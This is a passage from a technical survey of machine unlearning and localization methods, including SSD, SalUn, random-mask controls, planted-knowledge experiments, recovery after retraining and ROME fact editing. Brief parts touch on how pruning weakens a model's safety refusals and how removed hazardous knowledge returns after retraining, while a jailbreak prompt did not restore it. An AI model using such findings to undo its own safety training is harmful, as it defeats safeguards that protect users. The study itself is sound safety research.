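3. They restored deleted weights that scored highly on the refusals and had only narrowly missed the cut on the harmless data.

Restoring about two out of every million deleted weights in Qwen2.5-VL lowered the rate of harmful answers from 14.5 to 11.0 percent, which is 27 percent of the way back to the original. The other five models regained between 15 and 104 percent of what they had lost, though the model with the highest figure had lost only three points. These results are good evidence that the harmless calibration data gave low scores to some weights that matter for refusals. But in five of the six models, more than 60 percent of the loss remained. The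 rest of the damage may lie outside those attention heads, or be spread over too many weights for such a small repair to reach. Pruning the same model twice, once with refusals in the calibration sample and once without, would test the effect of the calibration data more directly.

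## Choosing which weights to change in unlearning

Importance scores depend on the data used to compute them, which is why pruning with scores from harmless text can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Unlearning methods use this dependence deliberately. Most of them score each weight on the forget set, compare that score with one from the retain set or all the training data, and change the weights that matter disproportionately for the forget set. The hope is that these weights contain what is specific to the forgotten examples, such as one person's face, and that weights that matter equally for both sets are needed for general skills, such as detecting faces.

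Unlearning usually aims to match a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, and such a model can still do well on the forgotten examples. In one experiment, a model trained without pictures of the sea still correctly classified 91 percent of them as natural scenes, because it had learned from other landscapes. If an unlearned model got every sea picture wrong, people could tell that someone had tampered with it. Researchers therefore compare the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. They also check that a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data, succeeds about as often on both models.

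### Fisher forgetting and Selective Synaptic Dampening

Fisher forgetting, which Golatkar, Achille and Soatto proposed in 2020, adds random noise to every weight. A weight gets more noise if its diagonal Fisher is high on the forget set relative to the retain set. Foster and colleagues tested it on a 100-class image classifier that had to forget rockets. Accuracy on the other 99 classes fell to 1.2 percent, about as low as guessing, compared with 72.8 percent for a retrained model. The method also took 16 times as long as retraining. Foster and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they cite earlier work that found the same two problems.

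Their own method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), leaves most weights alone:

1. Compute each weight's diagonal Fisher on all the training data, F. This only has to happen once, and the training data isn't needed afterwards.
2. Compute the same quantity on the forget set, F_f.
3. Select the weights for which F_f is more than α times F.
4. Multiply each selected weight by λF/F_f, or by 1 if that is smaller.

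With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with a Fisher value of 20 on the forget set and 1 overall is above the threshold, so SSD multiplies it by 1/20. SSD leaves a weight with values of 9 and 1 unchanged because it is below the threshold.

Foster and colleagues shrink weights instead of zeroing them so that a weight just above the threshold isn't treated the same as one far above it. At their settings, however, SSD is close to pruning. Every selected weight has F_f/F above α, so its multiplier is below λ/α. With α = 10 and λ = 1, each selected weight loses more than 90 percent of its value. For forgetting faces, they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which removes more than 99.8 percent.

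The right α also depends on the size of the forget set, because F includes the forget set. If the forget set is a share p of the training data, and F_r is the Fisher on the rest, then F = pF_f + (1 − p)F_r. So F_f/F can't exceed 1/p. When p is 1 percent, the ratio can reach 100. When p is 10 percent it can't exceed 10, and α = 10 selects nothing, not even a weight that only the forget set uses. (This assumes that the program averages squared gradients over single examples, which the published code didn't do.)

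In the rocket experiment, SSD changed 1.7 percent of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9 percent to 0, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3 to 74.5 percent, still above the retrained model. The attack identified 2.2 percent of the rocket pictures as training data, compared with 93.4 percent before unlearning and 1.0 percent for the retrained model. SSD took two minutes and retraining took thirty. SSD did about as well as the best of the four baselines, which all train the model further. One of them, UNSIR, left accuracy on rockets at 29 percent.

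SSD did less well where the forget set resembled the retain set. On the sea pictures its accuracy was 75 percent, 16 points below the retrained model's, so it forgot too much. Foster and colleagues also made a model forget 100 images chosen at random from ten classes. The attack then identified 72.7 percent of them, compared with 74.2 percent for the retrained model and 75.8 percent for the original, so leaving the model unchanged would have matched retraining about equally well.

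### A version without labels

SSD computes its Fisher values from training labels, which aren't always available. For example, a company may want to remove a catalogue of copyrighted pictures without knowing how its model's training data labelled them. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) replaces the Fisher values with a score that needs only the inputs. For each example, the method sums the squares of the model's outputs and computes the gradient of this sum with respect to each weight. A weight's score is the average size of its gradient over the examples. The rest of SSD stays the same.

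Unlike the empirical Fisher, this score doesn't vanish on examples the model fits well. In the two-weight network from earlier, where the empirical Fisher was 0, the squared output is 4 and its gradient is 4 for each weight, whatever the label.

SSD and the loss-free version gave similar results in most tests. In one test of forgetting the lamp class on a vision transformer, accuracy on lamps was 37 percent after SSD and zero after the loss-free version. Both versions depend on α. The table shows results for the loss-free version on the rocket class, with λ = 1.

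| α | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 74.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 75.7% | 0% |
| 25 | 76.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 71.9% |

A wide range of values works well, but results drop sharply on either side of it. Finding that range requires a test of whether the model has forgotten, and someone who has already discarded the training data can't retrain a model for comparison.

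### SalUn

*SalUn* (Fan, Liu et al., 2023) uses a simpler mask. It selects the half of the network's weights with the largest gradients of the loss on the forget set. The selection doesn't use the retain set, so the mask can include weights that matter for everything the network does. The training that follows is meant to protect performance on the retain set. It updates the selected weights using forget images with random wrong labels and retain images with their correct labels.

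Fan and colleagues measure performance by the average gap, which is the mean difference from a retrained model on four percentages: accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new images, and the result of a membership attack. For an image classifier forgetting a random tenth of its training data, SalUn's average gap was 1.15 points. The best of seven baselines, which pushes many weights towards zero during unlearning, had a gap of 2.26. For forgetting half of the data, SalUn's gap was 2.65 and the best baseline's was 3.72. For forgetting a whole class, SalUn and the best baseline tied at 0.56.

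The SalUn paper also applies the method to Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. After the model unlearned one of ten kinds of object, a separate classifier failed to find that object in 99.8 percent of the images generated from its name. Two existing methods for erasing concepts reached 99.4 and 42.5 percent, so SalUn's advantage over the better one was small on this measure.

### Resetting whole channels

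Deletion by Example Localization, the method in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, builds on research into where networks store individual training examples. It scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient on the forget set. It then scores each channel, a group of weights that produces one output of a layer, by averaging the channel's few highest weight scores. If it averages the top two, a channel with weight scores of 9, 7, 1 and 1 gets 8, and a channel with four scores of 5 gets 5. The method selects the highest-scoring channels until they contain about 30 percent of the network's weights, resets those weights to fresh starting values, and trains them on the retain set.

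The reasoning behind using channels is that scores for single weights are unreliable, and including a whole channel smooths out some of the errors. Combining channels with |w·g| worked better than using either alone. With 15 percent of the weights selected and a forget set drawn from two classes, forget-set accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 15.1 points for |w·g| on single weights, 12.3 points for the plain gradient on channels, and 1.6 points for |w·g| on channels.

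At 30 percent of the weights, the method came within 0.4 points of the retrained model's accuracy on that forget set, compared with 2.8 for SalUn and 11.2 for SSD. The method's accuracy on new images was 2.2 points below the retrained model's, compared with 4.6 for SalUn. On ImageNet-100, a harder image dataset, it again matched the retrained model's forgetting most closely, but its accuracy on new images was 5.2 points below the retrained model's. Training the whole model further on the retain set lost only 0.5 points there, but it forgot much less.

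### Masks for language models

WAGLE, by Jia and colleagues, is a method for choosing weights in large language models. Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025) write in *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* that WAGLE makes small changes to the gradients and selects the weights that respond most strongly. They object that this involves solving complex optimization problems, which could use up some of the computation that changing fewer weights is supposed to save.

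*Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* scores whole attention heads and neurons instead of single weights. In BERT-base, a small language model, this means ranking about 37,000 units instead of 110 million weights. The score estimates the effect of turning off each unit, using a gradient from one of the two data sets and half the diagonal Fisher from the other. Unlearning then changes only the top 10 percent of units.

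The gains over changing every weight were mostly small. On a reading test, the mask raised BERT's score after unlearning by 0.2 to 2.6 points, depending on the unlearning method. For RoBERTa, a larger model, the gains were at most about half a point. The forget sets in these tests had 128 examples, so on the classification tasks a single example changes forget-set accuracy by 0.8 points.

In the Wanda test mentioned earlier, keeping only a tenth of the weights within the chosen units changed the scores on the forget set and on new examples by less than half a point across five datasets. Wanda may have found the tenth that mattered, or almost any tenth might have worked about as well. Only a comparison with a random tenth would distinguish the two.

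One result was much better. A seven-billion-weight model had to forget facts about invented authors, and the researchers statistically compared its answers with those of a model that had never seen the facts. A low p-value in this test means the two models are clearly different. Negative preference optimization, which trains the model away from its original answers, got 0.001 when it changed all the weights and 0.27 with the mask. A simpler mask based only on forget-set gradients got 0.02. The researchers point out, however, that the p-value is very sensitive to training settings.

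### Different trained models, different results

Training a network with two different random seeds gives two models with different weights, and an unlearning method may work on one but not the other. Papers often test a method several times on a single trained model, which can't show whether the method works on models trained with other seeds.

Lanyon and colleagues measured how much it matters, using 75 separately trained image classifiers for each task and ten unlearning runs on each classifier. They split the variance of a result into a part due to training, σ²_train, and a part due to randomness in the unlearning itself, σ²_unlearn. If someone trains I models and unlearns J times on each, the variance of the average result is

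(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)/I.

Increasing J, the number of unlearning runs per model, reduces only the variance that comes from differences between runs on the same model. For UNSIR's accuracy on the forgotten class, the variance between models averaged 38.6 and the variance between runs averaged 22.9. With these variances, ten runs on one model give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, while one run on each of ten models gives 2.5.

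SSD is deterministic, so repeating it on the same model gives the same result. Foster and colleagues therefore reported most of their results without a margin of error. Across separately trained models, though, SSD's accuracy on the retained classes had a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. Estimating that accuracy to within one point would take 358 trained models on average. The loss-free version had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point, so one model would be enough.

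The coding error that Lanyon and colleagues corrected can't explain this gap, because SSD's retained accuracy varied even more with the original code. A more likely cause is that the few uncertain examples that dominate the empirical Fisher differ from one trained model to the next. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### The mask and the forgetting objective

Each of these methods combines a choice of weights with a way of changing them, so we can't tell from a good overall result which part produced it. Fan and colleagues tested four ways of forgetting a random tenth of the data, each with and without SalUn's mask. The table shows the average gap from a retrained model, in percentage points.

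| Way of forgetting | All weights | With SalUn's mask |
|---|---|---|
| Train on random wrong labels | 7.15 | 1.15 |
| Train further on the retain set | 3.78 | 2.37 |
| Estimate and subtract the examples' influence | 4.06 | 3.57 |
| Train to increase the loss on the forget set | 4.12 | 4.06 |

The mask helped a great deal when unlearning used random labels, but barely helped when it worked by increasing the loss. Almost all of the six-point gain in the first row comes from the membership attack. Training on wrong labels made 37 percent of the forgotten images look unseen without the mask and 14 percent with it, compared with 13 percent for the retrained model. The gap in forget-set accuracy stayed at 2.4 points. The mask therefore seems to restrain an objective that otherwise goes too far, and freezing some other half of the network might do the same. Fan and colleagues also found that larger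 masks cause too much forgetting and smaller ones too little, which fits this explanation.

*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning* reports the opposite result from a similar comparison, with the same network design, the same dataset and a random tenth of the data to forget. Training all the weights on wrong labels left forget-set accuracy 1.7 points away from the retrained model's. With SalUn's mask set to 30 percent of the weights, the gap grew to 3.8 points. The two papers used different mask sizes and tuned their baselines separately, so it's hard to say which is right, but an advantage that can reverse like this probably depends heavily on tuning.

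The same paper tested whether the scores need to come from the forget set. It kept the resetting and retraining fixed, selected 15 percent of the weights by channel, and changed only the score. When the forget set was a random sample, accuracy was 0.7 points from the target with scores from the forget set, 1.7 with scores from the whole training set, and 1.3 with weight magnitude. These differences are about as large as the margins of error. The examples in a random sample share little that the rest of the training data lacks, so there may be no weights specific to them. When the forget set came from two classes, the gaps were 1.6, 2.5 and 6.0 points, in the same order.

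For language models, the choice of objective mattered more than the mask. The transformer study removed knowledge about biological and cyber attacks from a model with seven billion weights. Each cell below gives accuracy on hazardous questions, which should fall, and then accuracy on general knowledge, which shouldn't. The original model scored 54.6 and 58.5 percent.

| Objective | All weights | Mask from forget-set gradients | Mask from the study's own score |
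|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the loss on the forget set | 29.9 / 40.8 | 29.3 / 40.3 | 29.6 / 41.5 |
| The same, while training on the retain set | 35.4 / 45.3 | 35.5 / 46.0 | 34.3 / 45.6 |
| Negative preference optimization | 43.0 / 49.0 | 42.5 / 49.0 | 41.8 / 49.3 |

Changing the objective moves the hazardous score by up to 13 points and the general score by about 8, while changing the mask moves either score by little more than one point. Part of the difference between objectives comes from how strongly each one changes the model, since the objectives that remove more hazardous knowledge also do more general damage. The study's own mask improves both scores in every row, compared with changing all the weights. But the masked runs also used learning rates three to four times higher, and this comparison didn't include a random mask of the same size, so the small gains may come from changing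 fewer weights by larger steps, regardless of which weights are chosen.

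## Testing chosen weights against random and known locations

Researchers can compare a mask with a random one to test whether its benefit depends on which weights it contains. They can also choose which weights a model uses to learn something, then test whether unlearning works better on those weights than on others.

### A random mask for SalUn

Habbati and colleagues ran a careful random-mask control on SalUn. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and made it forget one class at a time. All runs used SalUn's training on random wrong labels, with the same starting network, learning rate and number of training passes. The runs differed only in which weights could change: the half that SalUn selects, a random half, or all of them.

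All of these networks stopped predicting the forgotten class. Habbati and colleagues tested whether the activations just before the final layer still distinguished that class from the others. They averaged these activations over five pictures of the class and counted how many other pictures of the class had activations closer to this average than to the averages for the other classes.

| Network | Forgotten pictures recovered |
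|---|---|
| Unlearned with SalUn's mask | 93.2% |
| Unlearned with a random mask | 93.9% |
| Unlearned with no mask | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% |

Habbati and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether masks work equally well. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, since a small experiment may miss a real difference. They chose a margin of 5 percentage points in advance, slightly more than the variation they saw between random seeds. For SalUn's mask and the random one, the average difference was 0.6 points, and the test ruled out a true difference of more than 5 points in either direction (p < 0.001).

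A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the class from a network's internal activations, also gave results that differed by at most 0.2 points between masks. However, the probe recognized 98.0 percent of the forgotten pictures after SalUn and 91.8 percent in the network retrained without the class, a gap of only about six points. A 5-point margin is too wide for so small a range, so the measured differences are better evidence than the test result.

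The results on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes, are less conclusive. Recovery from five pictures was 25.5 percent with SalUn's mask, 26.7 with a random mask and 27.4 with none. The network retrained without the class also reached 25.5 percent, so this measure can't show which mask erases more. Results also varied so much between classes that Habbati and colleagues estimate they would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten. The comparisons between these masks showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence. The probe results were again close, differing by at most 0.6 points.

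### Why the masks behaved alike

Habbati and colleagues explain the CIFAR-10 result by where the gradients are. Before any masking, about 92 percent of the squared gradient on the forget set was in the network's final layer and the last two of its four main blocks, so any mask would mostly act on these late layers. But these layers also contain about 94 percent of the network's weights, calculated from the mask sizes they report. The gradient is therefore no more concentrated there than the weights are, and a random mask falls mostly in the late layers because most of the weights are there.

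They also tested this explanation by freezing the fourth block and the final layer, which left only a quarter of the weights free to change. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4 percent, so unlearning can nearly eliminate accuracy on a class without changing the last layers. On CIFAR-100, though, recovery from five pictures was 59.0 percent with these layers frozen, compared with 25.5 percent for SalUn. By this measure at least, moving the changes to other layers affected what remained in the network, but the probe recognized the class about equally well in both cases.

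Changing the importance score made little difference. A mask made from the half of the weights with the highest diagonal Fisher values led to 93.4 percent recovery on CIFAR-10. It contained mostly the same weights as SalUn's mask, with an overlap of 0.83 (weights in both masks divided by weights in either). Two random halves would have an overlap of about 0.33, because they share a quarter of the weights and together cover three quarters.

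Habbati and colleagues also argue that SalUn's masks are barely specific to the forgotten class. A mask for one class overlapped by 0.397 with masks for other classes and by 0.395 with a mask computed from the retain set. These values are only about a tenth of the way from chance to identical masks, though the paper describes the overlap as heavy. Masks computed from the same pictures with scrambled labels overlapped by 0.674, so the selection seems to depend on the pictures. Replacing SalUn's mask with a random one changed little, which is a better argument against it.

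### Random selection in language models

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and OLMo 2 with seven billion. The models first learned 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then had to forget a tenth of them. The researchers compared the top 10 percent of value vectors according to three localization methods with a random 10 percent, using negative preference optimization each time. A value vector is the set of output weights of one neuron in a transformer's MLP layers.

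As unlearning continues, it usually removes more of the target but also damages other knowledge more. A method can therefore look better just because its run stopped at a favorable point. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention throughout each run and calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

| Selection | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
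|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activation score | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection came first on both models. It also came first when Lee and colleagues compared forgetting at the point where each model had lost 5 percent of its general usefulness. On Llama, the gap between random selection and WAGLE is within the variation between random seeds, but on OLMo all the gaps are much larger than that. WAGLE normally selects single weights and MemFlex selects larger modules, but Lee and colleagues adapted both to select value vectors, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to either method.

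### Planting knowledge in known weights

Perhaps these methods failed because they chose the wrong value vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues arranged to know the right ones:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, letting all its weights change.
2. They chose a random 10 percent of its value vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They unlearned the forget set by changing either those planted vectors or a different random 10 percent.

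Changing the planted vectors worked no better than changing the others. The researchers tried four unlearning objectives on two models and measured two outcomes, and none of the 16 comparisons had a p-value below 0.3. With negative preference optimization on Llama, for example, the area under the curve was 0.619 for the planted vectors and 0.625 for the others. Unlike Habbati and colleagues, the researchers didn't test for equivalence, and with five random seeds they could have missed a modest advantage. The differences in area were very small, but the other measure varied more between seeds.

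Unlearning objectives mostly measure the model's final output and leave open how the weights should produce it. To check whether this explained the result, Lee and colleagues trained every MLP to reproduce the outputs it had before the model learned the forget set. Changing the other vectors achieved this about as well as changing the planted ones.

Adjusting a weight that didn't change during learning can still undo the effect of learning on an output. Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights are 1, and the input (1, 1) is a question about an invented author. The output is 2. We plant a false answer, 3, by raising w₁ to 2. We can then restore the output to 2 either by lowering w₁ back to 1 or by lowering w₂ to 0, even though planting the answer didn't change w₂.

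Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the planting is artificial. Ordinary training lets every weight change, and it's unclear whether their result carries over to models trained that way. They chose 10 percent partly because training that share worked about as well as training all the weights. The set-up favours localization in one respect, because it guarantees that the new knowledge changed only the chosen vectors. But the researchers chose those vectors at random. If ordinary training puts related facts in weights especially suited to them, other weights might be worse substitutes than they were here.

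Planted facts are also recent additions to a finished model. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models handling both images and text forgot knowledge from their original training more slowly than knowledge from later fine-tuning. The paper's theoretical explanation is that undoing the fine-tuning removes the later knowledge without any loss compared with the earlier model, while removing knowledge from the original training always damages something else under the paper's assumptions. Choosing the right weights might therefore matter more for older knowledge, but a planting experiment can't test this.

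### Scores that find planted text

Existing scores can find planted information fairly well. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) made language models memorize sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and trained only a random 1 or 0.1 percent of its value vectors. They then checked how many of the corresponding neurons each localization method found.

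Chang and colleagues planted each sentence in a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights by training 0.1 percent of the vectors, then had each method select 0.5 percent of the neurons. The best method, Hard Concrete, found 82.3 percent of the neurons whose vectors were trained, compared with 59.5 percent for a simple activation score and 0.5 percent for random selection. About five in six of the neurons Hard Concrete selected weren't planted ones, mostly because it had to select five times as many neurons as were planted. They also note that some of the trained vectors may not contribute to recalling the sentence.

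Hard Concrete freezes the model and trains an on-off switch for every neuron, with a penalty that favors recalling the sentence with as few neurons as possible. It adjusts all the switches together, so it can account for how neurons work in combination. Chang and colleagues think this explains why it outperforms methods that score neurons one at a time.

They also tested text that models had memorized in ordinary training, where nobody knows which neurons store it. They selected neurons for one passage, set them to zero, and measured how many tokens (words and pieces of words) the model still got right in that passage and in other memorized ones. The table shows the results for removing 0.5 percent of the neurons in the same Pythia model.

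| Selection | Drop on the chosen passage | Drop on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Activation score | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

Integrated gradients adds up gradients as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. It did less damage to other passages than Hard Concrete, but also removed less of the chosen passage. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may have selected the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages.

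Deleting neurons is a more demanding test of localization than unlearning by further training. Chang and colleagues point out that deletion gives little freedom to change the model's behaviour, so it has to hit neurons that matter. Training can change behaviour through neurons that had little to do with it, as lowering w₂ did in the two-weight network.

### Why silenced knowledge can return

Unlearning through the wrong weights can leave the original knowledge in place. In the two-weight network, suppose we planted the false answer by raising w₁ to 2, then suppressed it by lowering w₂ to 0. The input (0, 1) should give 1 but now gives 0. Training on that input raises w₂ back to 1 without changing w₁, so the output for the author question returns to 3, the false answer, without any further training on that question. If we had lowered w₁ instead, training on (0, 1) would have changed nothing.

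Here the damage to the other input is obvious. In a large network it may be too spread out to notice, so researchers train the unlearned model further and measure how much of the forgotten knowledge comes back. If accuracy on the forgotten facts fell from 80 to 20 percent during unlearning and then rises to 50, it has regained half of what it lost, though some of that gain could be new learning. If a model that never knew the facts rises from 20 to 35 percent with the same training, only about half of the 30-point gain is likely to be recovered knowledge.

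Using different data for the extra training avoids some of this problem. Researchers can retrain the model on half of the forgotten facts and test it on the other half, provided that the facts in one half give no clues about the other. They can also retrain it on retain data, which should contain none of the forgotten facts. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed by its method, JensUn++, didn't return after training of this kind.

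The accuracy at which retraining starts also matters, because a model that forgot less has less to recover. *Where, What, and How to Forget* compares unlearning methods after each has lowered accuracy on hazardous questions to about 40 percent. Its own method, which edits a small set of directions in the model, generally slowed recovery, but accuracy still rose substantially with more retraining.

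Changing the prompt is a weaker test of unlearning than retraining the model, because a model can pass many prompting tests and still keep much of what it seemed to forget. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), rephrased questions, a jailbreak prompt and five worked examples all failed to restore forgotten knowledge, but retraining the weights restored it.

Even a concept that returns slowly after unlearning may still be in the model. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) suggests that a concept returns quickly when unlearning has only suppressed it, and slowly when unlearning has moved its representation elsewhere. This is still a hypothesis. The way an edit changes the weights can also slow recovery. Proud and Fram found that edits to random features also resisted retraining. Comparisons of recovery therefore need a random control as much as comparisons of forgetting do.

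### Choosing layers by what they compute

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give some of the best evidence that where a model is edited can affect recovery of the original knowledge. They changed which sport a language model associates with each of 16 or 64 athletes. Earlier research suggested that certain MLPs first add the sport to the model's representation of the athlete, and that later components then extract it and turn it into an answer.

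Many localization methods rank components by their effect on the final answer, which may favour the extraction stage. Editing that stage could change the answer but leave the original sport in the model's activations, where a different kind of question might still retrieve it. Guo and colleagues instead tried to locate the lookup stage. They trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then trained only those MLPs and, for comparison, separately trained other selections of the same size.

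In the recovery test, each edited model was retrained on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested on the other half. Models edited in components chosen by their effect on the answer recovered up to 63 percent of the forgotten information, compared with about 20 percent for models edited in the lookup MLPs. The models with edited lookup MLPs also gave the new answer much more often on multiple-choice questions. Probes still found the original sport in the early layers of the models edited in components chosen by effect, with a peak accuracy of almost 100 percent.

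Guo and colleagues also tried randomly chosen components and randomly chosen MLPs, and report the same conclusions. The result is therefore less likely to come simply from editing fewer weights or editing only MLPs. But the recovery result comes from one task. When they made a model forget every player of one sport, the answer could be inferred from the remaining athletes, so recovery was too easy to be informative. In their other set of facts, recovery was too hard whichever components they had edited. The method also required manually analyzing how the models recall each kind of fact.

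### Personal data in known weights

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on models that learned personal data about 1,200 invented people. The researchers divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Training on a group's data changed only that group's weights, while the ordinary text mixed in throughout training could change all the weights. This is closer to normal training than the other planting experiments, although the researchers still set the locations in advance.

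They then unlearned three of the groups and measured how well each method targeted the planted weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight changed more than a randomly chosen weight outside the planted set, so 0.5 means no targeting. They tried several ways of measuring change and used the one most favourable to each method. SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization, was the best of the three existing methods at unlearning email addresses, but scored only 0.515. An oracle that could change only the planted weights scored 0.915.

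Boglioni and colleagues then retrained the unlearned models on questions about other people and asked about each forgotten person 200 times. The oracle leaked email addresses for the fewest people, followed by SimNPO and then the other two methods. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. That may be right, but the oracle also used a different forgetting objective from SimNPO, so we can't tell from the email result how much of the benefit came from location. Running the oracle's objective on a random mask of the same size would separate the effect of location from that of the objective.

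### When the mask covers half the model

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate neurons that matter only for the forget set from those that also matter for the retain set. It finds a circuit for each set and uses logic gates to describe how the circuit's neurons combine. The earlier example min(1, a + b) acts as an OR gate, because either a or b is enough to produce the output. Suppose this is the forget circuit, and the retain circuit needs both b and c. Removing the forget circuit requires changing a and b, but keeping the retain circuit requires leaving b and c alone. So a is a forget neuron, c is a retain neuron, and b is a conflict neuron.

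A solver makes these assignments for the whole model. CLUE then trains the forget neurons only to forget, and the conflict neurons to both forget and retain. The table shows one test, in which a model with seven billion weights had to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks but still tell positive text from negative.

| Method | Weights changed | Wrong answers on cyberattack questions | Accuracy on the retained task | Average accuracy on other tasks |
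|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 44.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
| Same forgetting objective, no mask | 100% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 38.4% |
| CLUE | 58% | 73.3% | 91.0% | 38.8% |

CLUE caused the most forgetting and gave the highest accuracy on the retained task. But that accuracy was 18 points higher than the original model's, so CLUE evidently trained the model on the task as well as preserving its existing ability. On unrelated tasks, CLUE lowered the model's score by almost 24 points, nearly as much as WAGLE did.

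Letting the conflict stage change all the weights lowered accuracy on the retained task by 26.4 points but hardly affected forgetting. Restricting the changes clearly helped, but the test again compared a mask with no mask, and a random mask covering 58 percent of the weights might have helped too. Because more than half of the weights changed, CLUE is also weak evidence that the forgotten knowledge is stored in a small, separate part of the model.

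### Why the studies disagree

An importance score can find the weights that learned something without improving the method that uses it. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the activation score found planted neurons far better than chance, but the same kind of score did no better than random selection when Lee and colleagues used it for unlearning. These results are compatible because Lee and colleagues retrained the selected vectors, and retraining can remove knowledge even through vectors that had nothing to do with it. Deleting neurons can't make up for a poor selection in this way.

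The studies also differ in whether they compare vectors or layers. Lee and colleagues drew both the planted vectors and the comparison vectors at random from the whole model, so both sets were spread over the layers in much the same way. Their result suggests that it doesn't matter which vectors within those layers one retrains. It provides little evidence about whether some layers are better than others, which Guo and colleagues tested. Habbati and colleagues' results fit this distinction. On CIFAR-100, freezing the last layers changed recovery from five pictures much more than replacing SalUn's mask with a random one did. Similarly, in pruning before training, the number of weights kept in each layer mattered more than which weights were kept.

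Finally, the studies measured success at different times. Lee and colleagues' two measures both describe the model before any further training, so a model that had only suppressed the knowledge could score as well as one that had removed it. Guo and colleagues found their clearest advantages when they retrained the model or asked a different kind of question. LACUNA's models would allow a more direct test. One could use the same objective to unlearn through the planted weights in one copy and through the same number of random weights in each layer of another, then retrain both copies the same way. If the planted weights still gave no advantage, it would be hard to argue that knowing the exact weights helps this kind of unlearning.

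## Locating and editing facts

Retraining can often remove knowledge by changing weights that had nothing to do with it. This seems harder with fact editing. ROME, a well-known fact editor, changes only one matrix in one layer, so its designers first tried to find where a model stores its facts.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for facts using causal tracing, which compares three runs of a model on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probabilities below are from an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

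1. The model reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save all the activations.
2. They run the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activations at one word and one layer. The rest of the network runs as usual, and they record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

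The tracing effect is the size of the recovery. If step 3 raised the probability to 0.462, restoring that one place would have undone half of the damage. The researchers repeat step 3 for every word and layer, though in practice they restore several neighbouring layers at once.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15, on the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs around that point had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

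Tracing can give high scores to redundant parts that ablation scores at 0. In the earlier example where the output is min(1, a + b), suppose noise sets both a and b to 0. Restoring either one brings the output back to 1, so both get the highest possible tracing score, whereas ablating them one at a time gives both a score of 0. A large tracing effect therefore shows that the restored activations carry enough information to recover the answer, but not that they are necessary for it.

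### Rewriting one matrix

The matrix that ROME changes, W, contains the output weights of all the neurons in one MLP layer. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the neurons' activations are a key k and the layer's output is the value Wk stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. It finds the key by averaging the activations at the end of "Space Needle" over about 50 short random contexts.
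2. It searches for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that k now retrieves v.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

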